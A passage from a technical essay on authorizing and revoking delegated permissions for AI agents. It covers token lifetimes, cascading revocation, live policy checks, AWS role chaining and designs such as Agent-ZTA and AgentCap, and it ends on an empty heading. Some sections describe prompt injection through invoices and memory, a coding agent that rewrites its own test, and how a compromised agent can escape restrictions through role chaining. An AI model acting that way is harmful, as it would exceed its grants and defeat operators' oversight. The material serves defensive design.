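If the agent pays one invoice a minute, always for the full amount its token allows, each payment exceeds Dana's new limit by $1,500.

| Arrangement | Old limit lasts | Payments over $500 | Total above the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour token from 09:00 | 3 hours | 180 | $270,000 |
| Ten-minute tokens, renewed against current policy | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 10 | Up to $15,000 |
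| Live check | Until the next request | 0 | $0 |

A cut just after 09:00 would have left the long token out of date for almost the whole day, at a cost of about $720,000.

The ten-minute arrangement needs 48 tokens per agent over eight hours instead of one. It also makes the agent depend on the issuer, since an outage of more than ten minutes stops all payments. Because the agent makes 480 payments a day, halving the exposure by halving the number of payments each token covers always doubles the number of renewals.

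Agents make the problem worse because they work fast. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures exposure as an agent's speed multiplied by its token's lifetime. If a token stays valid for 60 seconds after revocation, a person sending one request a second can make 60 more requests, while software sending 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

Parakhin therefore proposes tokens that expire after a fixed number of uses. The simulations compare four methods for an agent that performs 100 operations per time step.

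| Method | Limit on operations after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Server pushes the revocation out | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| System checks on use, with a delay | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Token expires after 60 steps | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Token expires after 50 uses | Number of uses | 50 |

All ten runs of each simulation gave the same figure, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real systems. The last method's 120-fold advantage over the third comes from the choice of 50 uses. At this speed the agent uses up a 50-use token in half a step, so it needs 120 of them in the time one 60-step token lasts.

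Capping the number of times a token can be used adds a limit that holds even if the agent suddenly speeds up, for instance because an attacker has taken it over. The cap works badly for slow agents, since one that makes a single payment a day could keep an old limit for seven weeks on a 50-use token. A token should therefore have both an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Something outside the agent also has to count the uses, and if several services accept the token, they have to share the count.

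### A fresh token can carry an old limit

Niyikiza recommends that the last token in a chain last only as long as a single tool call, while the root token covers the whole task. Frequent renewal adds little overhead, according to the draft, because holders can sign child tokens offline. But a child token signed offline can only reflect the limits in its parent token, which may be hours old.

In the earlier example, Dana's software holds a root token for up to $10,000 until 20:00. After the cut at 14:00, it can still sign $2,000 tokens for the planning agent, which can sign new ones for the payment agent. The payment agent could therefore spend $2,000 at 19:55 with a token issued two minutes earlier. Short-lived tokens at the end of the chain limit what a thief can do with the payment agent's key, but the company's old policy can stay in effect until the root token expires.

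To bring the delay down to ten minutes, the company has to shorten the root token's lifetime too. Each agent then needs a new token every ten minutes, though only the root's renewal involves the server. Under Niyikiza's rule that a child can't outlive its parent, a root token issued at 13:59 and every token derived from it expire by 14:09. Without the rule, the root could produce a child at 14:08 and a grandchild at 14:17, each valid for ten minutes, and the old limit would last until 14:27.

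### When Dana gains authority

Live evaluation can also give an agent more power without anyone deciding to. Suppose that at 14:00 the company promotes Dana instead and raises her limit to $50,000. Whether the planning agent's limit also rises depends on how she worded her grant.

| Dana's grant | Limit at 09:00 | Live, after a cut to $500 | Live, after a rise to $50,000 | Sealed at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
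| "Up to $2,000" | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| "Whatever I may do" | $10,000 | $500 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The $50,000 limit doesn't break the intersection rule, because the agent still has no more authority than Dana. But Dana trusted it with $10,000, and nobody asked her about the rest. She may have forgotten that the grant exists.

Sealing prevents this only if the issuer writes the actual figure into the token. If the token instead grants "whatever Dana may do" and the bank has to look that up, the agent's permissions grow whenever her job gives her more. A wildcard such as Asor's `crm.*` can widen too. An easy precaution is to put a maximum in every grant, as in the first row. A change in company policy can then lower the agent's limit, but never raise it above what Dana chose.

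A stated maximum doesn't determine what should happen to the agent's limit when the company reverses a cut to Dana's. Under live evaluation, the agent's limit automatically returns to $2,000. This is convenient after a budget freeze, but dangerous if the company made the cut because it suspected the agent. In that case, the company should have revoked the agent's grant and left Dana's limit alone.

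### Should a sub-grant survive when its grantor loses the right?

A system that revokes the planning agent's grant must also decide what happens to the payment agent's permissions. Griffiths and Wade, database researchers at IBM, worked on the same problem in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976). In their system, the creator of a table could let other users read or change it and pass those rights on. Revoking a grant had to leave permissions as if that grant had never been made. Revocation therefore cascades, meaning that the system also removes any grants the recipient could not have made without the revoked one.

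In one example, users A, B and C each give X rights over a table of employees, and X passes some of those rights on to Y.

| Grant | Time | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to X | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B to X | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| X to Y | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C to X | 30 | Yes | No | Yes |

At time 35, B revokes its grant. X keeps the right to delete, because C granted it too. Y loses that right, because when X passed it on at time 25, X had it only from B. Y keeps the rights to read and insert, which X already had from A.

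The times also prevent two users from keeping a revoked right by granting it to each other. Suppose X passes a right to Y, and Y passes it back. When the owner revokes the original grant to X, a program that only looked for another source would find Y's grant and leave both users with the right. But Y's grant came after X's, so X couldn't have relied on it to grant the right to Y. Two agents that delegate to each other could create the same loop by accident.

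Even with a precise rule, the first algorithm had a mistake. When X granted Y the same right twice, the system kept only the earlier time. Suppose A grants X a right at time 10, X grants it to Y at 15, B also grants it to X at 20, and X grants it to Y again at 25. If A then revokes its grant, Y should keep the right through B, but the system removes it because the only recorded grant from X to Y, at 15, came before B's. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the algorithm could wrongly remove rights in this way and corrected it by allowing several recorded grants of the same right between the same two users.

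A grantor may not want a second source to keep a right alive after a revocation. If A gives X a right so that X can pass it to Y, A will expect revoking it to remove Y's right too. But Y may keep the right if B gave X the same right before X passed it on, and A has no way to find out. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant, so that revoking it removes every later grant with the same label, even if the right also came from another source. Agents need something similar for tasks. If Dana and a colleague both use the planning agent to pay S2, cancelling Dana's job should end the payment agent's authority for her invoices but not for her colleague's. Niyikiza's child tokens already have the necessary link to one particular parent.

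The person revoking a grant does not always want the revocation to cascade. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini say that the grants an employee made should stay if the employee moves to another position, but should go if the employee has abused their rights. To allow for revocation without cascading, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) added a non-cascading form in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*. Hagström and colleagues later classified revocations by three choices, which Cramer and Casini describe.

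| Choice | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Affect only the direct recipient | Affect everyone further along too |
| Dominance | Leave other people's grants to the recipient alone | Override those that depend on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete the grant, so that someone can grant it again | Add a prohibition that also blocks new grants |

The choices for propagation, dominance and resilience give eight kinds of revocation. Cramer and Casini found that under some of them, the result depends on the order in which people act. Suppose A has given a right to both B and C, and B is about to give it to C as well. Meanwhile, A is about to revoke B's right, using the second option for propagation and dominance and the first for resilience. If A acts first, C is unaffected, but if B acts first, C loses all access, including what A had granted directly. Agents that delegate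 many times a minute would run into this problem far more often than people do.

For agents, cascading seems the better default, because a chain can contain sub-grants that no person remembers or ever saw, and issuing a replacement takes little effort. The intersection rule already cascades under live evaluation, since no current set of policies links the payment agent to Dana once her grant is gone. Tallam's five-plane architecture would let the sub-grant survive, as it judges each link by what the delegator could confer at the time. If a company wants the invoices paid after Dana changes jobs, it can arrange this more openly by having her successor adopt the grant before the company removes hers.

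### Why a live check can be out of date

A live check reads a database, and large databases keep copies in many places. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube. The system keeps copies of its data in more than 30 locations, and a change takes time to reach them all.

A delay in applying permission changes can cause what "Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" calls the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can see a document, then asks Charlie to add something to it. If the permission check uses a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new text. The order of changes matters too. If Alice removes Bob's access to a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it, a system that applies the second change without the first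 would show Bob those documents.

Always reading the latest permissions would solve this, but it would require slow communication between regions and make the service less reliable. Zanzibar instead timestamps every change, giving it a later time than any change that led to it. When Charlie saves the new text, Zanzibar issues a marker called a zookie, which encodes the current time, and the application stores it with the text. Zanzibar then checks any later request to see that text against permissions at least as recent as the marker, which include Bob's removal. Most markers are more than ten seconds old by the time someone uses them, so a nearby copy of the permissions is usually recent enough.

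Bob might still see the old text for a few seconds, which does little harm because he could already have read it, but a payment made during those seconds is a new loss. Zanzibar checks requests to modify a document against the latest permissions, a stricter rule than it applies to reading. A payment service should do the same, even though the check is slower. The delegation graph in *Overlaying Governance* also works only if the query reads a copy of the graph that includes the revocation.

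### A request and a revocation can always race

Suppose the decision point reads the latest policy at 14:00 and approves $2,000, the company's cut to Dana's limit reaches the database 20 milliseconds later, and the bank sends the money 30 milliseconds after that. The payment exceeds Dana's new limit even though every component worked correctly. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) calls this race unavoidable, because the request and the revocation start in different places and neither has to wait for the other. Faster networks narrow the gap. Delaying the company's change until the bank has finished would put the two events in order, but the payment would still go through.

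The IBM database allowed a wider gap to save time. It looked up a user's rights to a table once per transaction, a group of commands treated as a unit, and reused the answer, so a revocation after the lookup had no effect until the transaction ended. This is reasonable for a short transaction. But if an agent platform treated an eight-hour workday as one transaction, a revoked permission could keep working for up to eight hours, as it could with an eight-hour token.

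In *Authorization Propagation*, Tallam compares three times at which a system could check a longer job.

| Time of check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Start of the job | The agent uses permissions that someone has since withdrawn |
| Each access | The job stops halfway, and someone may have to undo part of it |
| Before delivering the result | The agent does work that nobody may then receive |

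Tallam regards when to check permissions as a matter of governance, but favours checking each access. A check before delivery suits an agent that writes a report, but is useless as the only check on a payment agent because the money has already gone by then.

### Must evaluation happen at execution?

Bucci and colleagues drafted a threat model for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. One of the threat model's four axioms is that evaluation must occur at execution, not when someone issues a credential or starts a session. The draft also makes failing closed the default but allows designers to justify exceptions such as emergency access.

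Bucci and colleagues ask for more than rechecking the policies. A credential and the task behind it have separate lifetimes, so renewing a token at 3 a.m. doesn't show that anyone still wants the job started at 9 a.m. If Dana's company has decided to pay its March invoices through another bank, every policy may still allow the payment agent to pay them again.

The draft mainly addresses the case of a person who can no longer revoke anything. If Dana falls seriously ill, her name stays in the company's policy and her grant remains valid, so a live check still approves every payment. The draft distinguishes five conditions.

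| The person's condition | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent follows current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | The agent continues within earlier instructions |
| Impaired | The agent does only what the person approved in advance for this condition, and new instructions wait |
| Unresponsive | Authority passes to someone the person chose beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | The designated authority takes over, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

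The case is strongest for agents that manage an individual's money or medical care for years. These conditions are hard to tell apart. The draft proposes inferring them from a person's presence, responsiveness and usual behaviour, and leaves open who has the authority to decide. A holiday could look like an illness, and if control transfers when Dana stops responding, someone who can block Dana's messages has a reason to do so. A company could address most of the risk without monitoring anyone's behaviour by naming a second person who can revoke each grant.

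Niyikiza's draft instead prioritizes letting a bank verify a chain without contacting the issuer. It presents coarser control as an inherent consequence and leaves the revocation of individual tokens out of scope. Short lifetimes limit the damage an outdated token can do. Replacing the issuer's signing key would invalidate old tokens immediately, but it would also stop every agent whose chain starts from that key, so it suits a stolen key better than a change to Dana's limit. A later document may define revocation by lineage, in which withdrawing a token also invalidates the tokens derived from it but not other grants that the same agent holds. Each service that accepts the chain would enforce this, so notice of the revocation would still have to reach every service. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation's description of revocation across offline chains as "largely unsolved".

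Because of the race, no design can fully satisfy the Foundation's axiom, so both approaches accept some delay before a permission change takes effect. With a live check, the delay depends on the network, and a lost connection stops the work. With a sealed token, the issuer chooses the delay in advance, and the work continues through an outage. A live check is worth the stoppages for payments, but an agent that reads public price lists could reasonably use a sealed token that lasts a day. Some designs add a live check to a sealed token, which makes them partly dependent on a connection again.

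### When the agent itself changes

At noon, the payment agent's operator might replace its language model, connect a web browser or let the agent save lessons from past invoices. The agent's name, key and policies would stay the same, so a live check and a sealed token would both produce the same results as before. Bucci and colleagues exclude the agent's condition from their threat model and call it an unsolved problem.

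*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes, in one example, a coding agent that a user has authorised to find out why a test fails. The agent later saves untrusted output from a tool as a rule for future work, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and passes the next stage to another agent that releases software. If the original grant remains in force, the changed system can inherit access that the user meant for the original agent.

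In the paper's scheme, each grant sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it and a "transition envelope" that lists the kinds of change that can happen without suspending the grant. A monitor outside the agent's control watches for changes. If a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling.

| Change | Why the old grant may no longer fit | Possible response |
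|---|---|---|
| The operator switches models | A different model now chooses the payments | Continue only if the grant allows such a switch |
| The operator adds a web browser | The agent can have effects that Dana never considered | Recalculate what it may do |
| The agent hires a sub-agent | Dana never evaluated the sub-agent | Give it only the authority for its own sub-task |
| The job moves from drafting payments to sending them | Mistakes become harder to reverse | Require separate permission to send |
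| Text from an invoice enters long-term memory | The invoice's author may influence later payments | Check whether the text can affect a payment |

The move from drafting to sending is easy to miss because the agent hasn't changed. If the agent switches to another provider's model, it may need the same permissions as before, but Dana might have trusted only the old provider.

The system can reduce the agent's authority below the ceiling at any time, and can expand it again, up to the ceiling, if the agent meets conditions stated in the grant, such as passing a set of tests. Good results can never raise the ceiling, because an agent may be able to produce such evidence itself. Raising the ceiling requires a new grant from the user. This requirement also prevents the widening that followed Dana's promotion.

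The paper offers a model and a proof, but the hard part in practice would be noticing the changes that matter. A company can record which model and tools an agent uses and compare them before each payment. Memory is harder to track because it may change with every invoice. Suspending the grant after each change would make the agent useless, but ignoring memory could let planted text influence payments for weeks. The paper's test is whether a change can influence a protected action, and almost any text a language model remembers might. Renewing tokens every ten minutes wouldn't catch a change in memory, because the server compares the request with the company's policies, which haven't changed.

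## Can a fixed ceiling be combined with a live check, and at what cost?

A system can use a sealed token and current policies together, allowing an action only if both allow it. The token then sets the delegated ceiling, *D*, and the live check determines how much of that ceiling the agent may use at the moment:

*E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *L*(*t*)

Here *L*(*t*) is the set of actions that current policies allow at time *t*. However *L*(*t*) changes, *E*(*t*) stays within *D*.

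Suppose the planning agent holds a signed token for payments of up to $2,000, and the company keeps live records of Dana's own limit and of her grant. The table shows the agent's limit per payment after each of three events.

| Event | Token only | Live records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cuts Dana's limit to $500 | $2,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Someone deletes the $2,000 limit from the live record of Dana's grant | $2,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
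| The company's policy service stops responding | $2,000 | No payments | No payments |

The combination applies the company's cut at once and limits the damage from the accidental deletion, but it stops working whenever the live check does. It also slows down deliberate increases. If Dana wants the agent to handle payments of $5,000, she has to edit the live record and issue a new token.

### Restricting one agent because another was compromised

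In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed use the live check for something ordinary policies leave out, the security condition of the agents themselves. ZTA stands for zero trust architecture, an approach set out in a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which being on the right network is not enough to get access. Slightly simplified, their rule is

*E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *M*(*t*) ∩ *K*(*t*)

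*D* lies within every grant on the chain that the request relies on. *K*(*t*) is what current policy allows, given the reported condition of the acting agent and of the agents before it. *M*(*t*) is what the system currently allows on this branch of the work, which may be everything, a restricted set, or the very short list allowed in a "jail" mode.

When a request arrives, the decision point verifies the agent and its chain and refuses anything outside *D* before it considers any agent's condition. It then selects the earlier agents whose condition matters for this action, reads the latest accepted reports about them, and refuses the action if any report rules it out. An agent with two chains of authority can't combine their permissions or switch chains to avoid a restriction.

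In Khan and Syed's chain from a user through agents A and B to agent C, C may read and write one resource. In their sample policy, A's condition matters for writing but not for reading.

| Situation | C reads | C writes |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | Allow | Allow |
| A is degraded | Allow | Refuse |
| The report on A is missing or out of date | Allow | Refuse |
| C has taken in untrusted input, and its branch is in jail mode | Only if the jail list includes it | Refuse |
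| An agent outside the chain is degraded | Allow | Allow |

C's credentials and ceiling stay the same throughout. If A recovers, C can get its write permission back without a new grant, but C's permissions can never exceed *D*.

A problem at the end of a chain can also lead the system to restrict agents further up. If the payment agent reads a planted instruction in an invoice, the system can restrict the planning agent's work on that batch of invoices without restricting its other jobs. In jail mode, a branch might keep the right to read approved diagnostic files but lose the right to write, publish or delegate. These restrictions only change which requests the system approves, so a real sandbox is needed to stop a compromised program from reaching the network some other way.

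Khan and Syed offer formal properties and worked examples but no measurements. One property, that a worse report never gives an agent more permissions, holds only if somebody writes the policy that way. The model also relies on a separate monitor for the hard part, which is detecting that A is compromised. If the monitor misses the compromise, A keeps its permissions. False alarms stop legitimate work, so an attacker who can make an agent look suspicious can halt the company's payments.

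The sample policy may also allow too much reading. If an attacker controls A, C can keep reading confidential files and pass what it finds back up the chain. Khan and Syed allow for stricter policies, and a company would probably want one for anything confidential.

### Sealed limits with live revocation

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts most of the rules in the token and checks for revocation live. An agent asks for permission before each tool call, and a policy engine issues a signed token for that call if the request passes every check. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A gateway in front of the tool then verifies the token and checks the time, its remaining uses and whether anyone has revoked it.

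An agent can delegate such a token to another agent in the same session. The child token must keep the parent's action and resource, can't last longer or allow more uses, and must allow fewer further delegations. When the last agent presents its token, the gateway works back towards the policy engine's original token. At each hop, it verifies the signature, compares the child's limits with the parent's limits as recorded at delegation, and checks for revocation. It repeats all these checks on every call.

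Revoking the planning agent's token would therefore stop the payment agent on its next attempt. But lowering Dana's limit would not affect a token that the engine has already issued, because the gateway compares the token with the snapshot, not the current policy. This hardly matters if the token lasts 30 seconds. If an administrator set the lifetime to eight hours, the company would have to revoke the token as well as edit the policy.

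Because a child token must keep the same resource, the planning agent couldn't narrow a right to pay three suppliers to a right to pay only S2, unless the company had defined paying S2 as a separate permission. AgentCap instead controls recipients by refusing a payment if the recipient's details come only from untrusted text. This helps against a planted account number, but it doesn't let one agent limit another to a particular supplier.

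### How Amazon Web Services does it

AWS has offered a combination like this for years. A program can "assume" a role, which gives it temporary credentials with that role's permissions. Whoever requests the credentials can attach a session policy to restrict them further. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the session gets the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy, so a session policy can't grant permissions the role lacks.

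AWS fixes the session policy when it issues the credentials, but later changes to the role's policy still take effect. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS evaluates the permissions each time someone uses the credentials. In AWS's example, a role may list, read, write and delete files in a storage folder, and the session policy leaves out deletion. The table adds two later changes to the role.

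| Role's policy at the time of the request | Session without a session policy | Session with the session policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | List, read, write, delete | List, read, write |
| Company removes writing | List, read, delete | List, read |
| Company adds changing the folder's settings | List, read, write, delete, change settings | List, read, write |

The session policy works as a ceiling, and removing a permission from the role also removes it from sessions that have already started. A policy on the folder itself can also forbid everyone from deleting it, and AWS enforces that prohibition even if another policy allows deletion.

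AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a customer can revoke temporary credentials. The page on their permissions states that this is impossible, whereas AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* states that it is possible, but that the customer must also change the permissions of the user or role to stop an attacker from using them. In practice, the change of permissions blocks the credentials. AWS records when it creates each set of credentials, so a customer can add a rule to the role that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time.

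AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this rule applies to everyone using the role, but not to anyone who assumes it afterwards. If twenty payment agents share a role and one is compromised, the company has to cut off all twenty. The compromised agent can then start a new session along with the others, unless the company also takes away its right to assume the role. Giving each agent its own role would avoid stopping the other nineteen, but the company would have more roles to maintain.

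The larger gap appears when a program uses one role's credentials to assume another role, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS does not evaluate the policies attached to the credentials that made the request. The caller gives up its old permissions and takes on those of the new role.

Suppose an agent's session under role A may only read files, while role B may read and delete them. If the agent can assume role B, it can delete files, even though an intersection of the two roles would allow only reading. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the new session can last at most an hour, which is still long enough to delete a great many files.

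A company can restore the intersection by attaching A's restrictions to the new session as a session policy. AWS does not check that this was done when it calculates permissions, and a compromised agent that makes the request itself will leave the restrictions out. Trusted software should therefore request the second session, or the first session should not have permission to assume other roles. AWS combines a fixed ceiling with live policies for a single hop but leaves the rest of the chain to the customer.

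### The computation is cheap

Three of the projects measured how long their checks take. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 of every 100 checks finished.

| Design | What the test timed | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash, AIP | Verifying a single-hop token | 0.049 ms (Rust), 0.189 ms (Python) on average | Apple M3 Max, 1,000 runs |
| Prakash, AIP | Verifying a chain of five delegations | 0.745 ms (Rust), 0.447 ms (Python) | Same computer, 100 runs |
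| Suresh and Gao, AgentCap | Verifying one token | 0.080 ms median | 10,000 runs, hardware not stated |
| Suresh and Gao, AgentCap | A three-level delegation chain | 0.151 ms median | Same test |
| Muruaga, *Bounded Agents* | All six checks on one action | 0.05 ms median, 0.24 ms at the 99th percentile | Idle laptop, five sets of 20,000 calls |

The systems did different work on different machines, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The figures also leave out much of what a real deployment would do. Muruaga's timing excludes network time, fetching policies from another computer, and writing to the audit store. When the same laptop was busy with other programs, the 99th percentile rose to between 0.35 and 0.43 milliseconds, and one set of calls reached 0.66. Narrowing the permissions for a new agent added a median of 0.015 milliseconds, but only once per hop.

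Prakash also timed a whole job in which one agent delegated to another, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, creating, delegating and verifying the tokens took 2.4 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%, while the language model took almost all the time. Verification alone averaged about 1.5 milliseconds, several times the benchmark figure for so short a chain, so the benchmark times don't carry over exactly to a whole job.

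A network trip takes longer than the computation, but usually not long enough to matter. Suppose each live check takes 20 milliseconds to reach the company's policy service and return. That would add about 0.7% to the running time of Prakash's job. An agent making 200 payments would wait four seconds in total, spread over work that takes much longer. The delay does matter when software makes thousands of small calls without consulting a language model each time, or when a check has to contact several organisations one after another.

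### Size, dependence and disclosure

The designs differ more in how much they put in each request, what happens during an outage, and who can see the company's arrangements. The table covers the case where the company runs the decision point or token server and a separate service, such as Dana's bank, receives the requests.

| | Server issues a token at each hop | Holders sign child tokens | Live policies only | Child tokens plus a live check |
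|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to the company's server | One per delegation | One for the root token | At least one per action | One for the root token, then at least one per action |
| What the agent sends | One token | The whole chain of tokens | Possibly just an identifier | The whole chain of tokens |
| During a server outage | No new delegations, but existing tokens work | Work continues until the tokens expire | Work stops | Work stops, unless the service has an offline rule |
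| What the bank learns | The final limits, and perhaps the agents' names | Everyone's limits and the structure of the chain | The answer to each question | The chain, and the answer to each question |
| What the company's server learns | Every delegation | The root grant | Every action | Every action |

A whole chain can be too large to send in a request's headers, where a token normally goes. Niyikiza estimates that each token typically takes up 1 to 4 KB, so a chain of three would need 3 to 12 KB. Many web servers reject requests whose headers exceed 4 to 8 KB. The draft therefore recommends sending the chain in the request body, so the services along the way have to be built to look for it there.

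Prakash's tokens are much smaller than Niyikiza's. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five stays under 2.5 KB, which fits in most headers. This is probably partly because an added block in Biscuit only needs to contain new restrictions, while each of Niyikiza's tokens repeats every tool and limit. Long lists of suppliers would make either format bigger.

A combined system is still exposed to outages of the live check, and Agent-ZTA also depends on fresh reports about the agents' condition. If the monitor watching the planning agent stops reporting, Khan and Syed's default is to refuse every action for which that agent is relevant, even when every policy is available and allows the action. They acknowledge that this reduces availability. A company could reduce the number of refusals by treating fewer agents as relevant to each action, but the system would then not account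 for a compromise of any agent left out.

Niyikiza's tokens also disclose information, because they are signed but not encrypted and anyone who receives a chain can read it. According to the draft, a chain can reveal who delegated to whom, the task, the tools, the limits on their arguments, and keys that let a recipient link one job with another. For a single payment of $1,500 to S2, Dana's bank would see the names of all five suppliers and her $10,000 limit. Someone who steals a chain can learn how the company organises its payments, even if they can't use the chain.

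With a live check, the policies stay on the company's server, and the bank gets only a yes or no to each question it sends. If the number of questions were unlimited, the bank could still find Dana's exact limit, in whole dollars up to $10,000, with at most 14 of them by halving the remaining range each time. The live check also reveals every action to the company as it happens. An employer may want that, but it is less welcome if an outside firm runs the policy service for many companies and can watch all their agents.

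Combining the two methods between organisations requires both kinds of disclosure. Extending Agent-ZTA across companies would also require each company to tell its partners promptly if one of its agents had been compromised. Khan and Syed don't prescribe a protocol for sharing these reports, and Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run systems to future work. For now, the combined designs suit a single organisation much better than a chain that crosses several.

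### Stricter checks for riskier actions

Since the live check accounts for most of the overhead, several designs vary it with the action the agent is about to take. Khan and Syed's policy checks A's condition for writes but not for reads. Niyikiza requires a record of used proofs for payments, but not for reads where a repeated request does no damage.

Muruaga adds human approval above a threshold. The system gives each action a score,

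*I* = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × potential damage + *w*₃ × data sensitivity

and if the score exceeds the threshold, the agent needs an approval that covers only that exact action, with those exact details, once. The table uses invented scores, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.6.

| Action | Irreversibility | Potential damage | Sensitivity | Score | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
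| Pay S2 $1,500 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | No |
| Change S2's bank details | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Yes |

The change of bank details scores higher because it could misdirect every later payment. The payment passes even though it is nearly impossible to reverse, and twenty more like it would also pass. The score covers only one action at a time, so Muruaga's separate running budget has to limit the total.

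Checking an approval takes about 0.01 milliseconds, but waiting for a person to give it takes far longer, so the threshold for requiring approval matters a great deal. Muruaga suggests choosing it so that fewer than 1% of actions wrongly go ahead without approval and the approval burden stays below 15%. If that burden means the share of actions needing approval, an agent that makes 480 payments a day could send someone up to 72 requests, and most people would read the later ones less carefully.

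The approval requirement must also carry over when one agent delegates to another. Niyikiza's basic design doesn't include approvals, and the draft calls for anyone who adds them to specify how child tokens preserve the requirement. Otherwise, the planning agent might need Dana's approval for a large payment, while the payment agent could make it without approval because its child token omits the condition.

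AgentCap's check depends on the agent's record as well as the action. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Every refusal or suspicious result multiplies the score by 0.7, and every normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. A new agent's score falls to 0.27 after three bad results in a row, and the system then revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it. This makes it risky for a compromised agent to test the limits of its permissions, since each refused attempt lowers its score.

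It also penalizes honest mistakes heavily. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. By Suresh and Gao's formulas, one refused request lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can send money again. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings and report that the legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, but that doesn't show what happens to a payment agent after an ordinary error. An attacker who can provoke a single refusal could keep the agent from paying anyone for most of a day.

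A system that uses a lighter check should still check every call. Surapani and colleagues argue for authorizing each tool call separately, including low-risk reads, instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start. A read may look harmless on its own but supply the data for a later leak.

The ceiling can make it safer to relax the live check during an outage. A bank that can't reach Dana's company might accept payments of up to $100 each and $500 in total based on the token alone, and refuse anything over those limits until the connection returns. Someone who cuts the connection on purpose could then spend up to $500, so the company should choose a total it can afford to lose. The bank would have to keep the running total itself, since it can't reach the company's server.

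## When does intersecting the policies give the wrong answer?

Even when a system correctly computes the intersection from current policies and a complete chain, it can refuse a legitimate request or allow a harmful one. The rule works best when an agent's authority comes entirely from the person it works for, the agent has a single parent, and its permissions don't run out with use. Real agents often don't meet these conditions.

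### When the delegate has authority of its own

Suppose Dana asks a payroll service how much her department spent on salaries last month. The service has to read twelve salary records to answer. Dana is entitled to the total but may not see the records, so intersecting her permissions with the service's leaves no permission to read them, and the service can't calculate the total.

Unix has had a way around this since the 1970s. A program normally runs with the rights of whoever starts it, but the owner of a program file can set a marker called setuid, which makes the program run with the owner's rights instead. For example, users might not be allowed to open the file that records everybody's computer time, but they can run a setuid program that prints only their own entry. This amplification of their rights is controlled because they gain only what the program does with the file, and they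 can't change the program.

The control fails if the program doesn't check its input carefully. A setuid program that lets the user name a file and then writes to it with the program owner's rights is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace this danger to "ambient authority", which a program uses without choosing it. When a Unix program opens a file, it names the file but not the right it relies on. They point out that the compiler was entitled to write to the billing file, and its only mistake was using that right for a customer's debugging output. In their solution, the compiler holds one key for billing, accepts another from the customer for debugging output, and uses each only for its own purpose. Separate keys don't help if a program tries them all until one works, so it has to record what each key is for when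 it receives the key.

On this view, a delegate may use authority from several sources, as long as it names the source for each use. Bucci and colleagues also accept that a delegate may combine the authority it received with permissions it holds independently, but can't pass on authority it lacks. Suppose Dana also asks the payroll service to save the total in her own folder, which the service has no standing permission to use.

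| What the service does | Authority it names | Intersection | Named authority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the twelve salary records | Its own | Refuse | Allow |
| Save the total in Dana's folder | Dana's | Refuse | Allow |
| Save the total over the payroll archive, at Dana's request | Dana's | Refuse | Refuse |

The service is allowed to write to the archive, but Dana isn't. The service uses Dana's authority for any file she chooses, so her request can't damage the archive.

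Even when the authority is named, the service's answers can reveal individual salaries to Dana. If her department had only one employee, the salary total would be that person's salary. If she asks for the total before and after someone joins, she can work out the newcomer's pay by subtraction. Whoever is responsible for the salary data therefore has to restrict the answers as well as access to the data.

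If an AI agent's language model chooses whose authority to use, planted text may lead it to use its own authority for somebody else's request. It is safer to build the choice into the tools, as Java's `doPrivileged` does for library code. A "department total" tool could always use the service's authority and run one fixed query, while a "save file" tool could always use the user's authority.

The service at the end of the chain usually can't make this choice. *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that access control lists, which record who may use each resource, can't support correct access decisions when more than two principals interact, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. Its examples include cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as a payment request to the visitor's bank. The bank receives a genuine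 login and can't tell that the page chose the payment. A record of the delegation chain would identify the page, but the bank would still need to know whose authority the payment relied on.

### Grants from two parents

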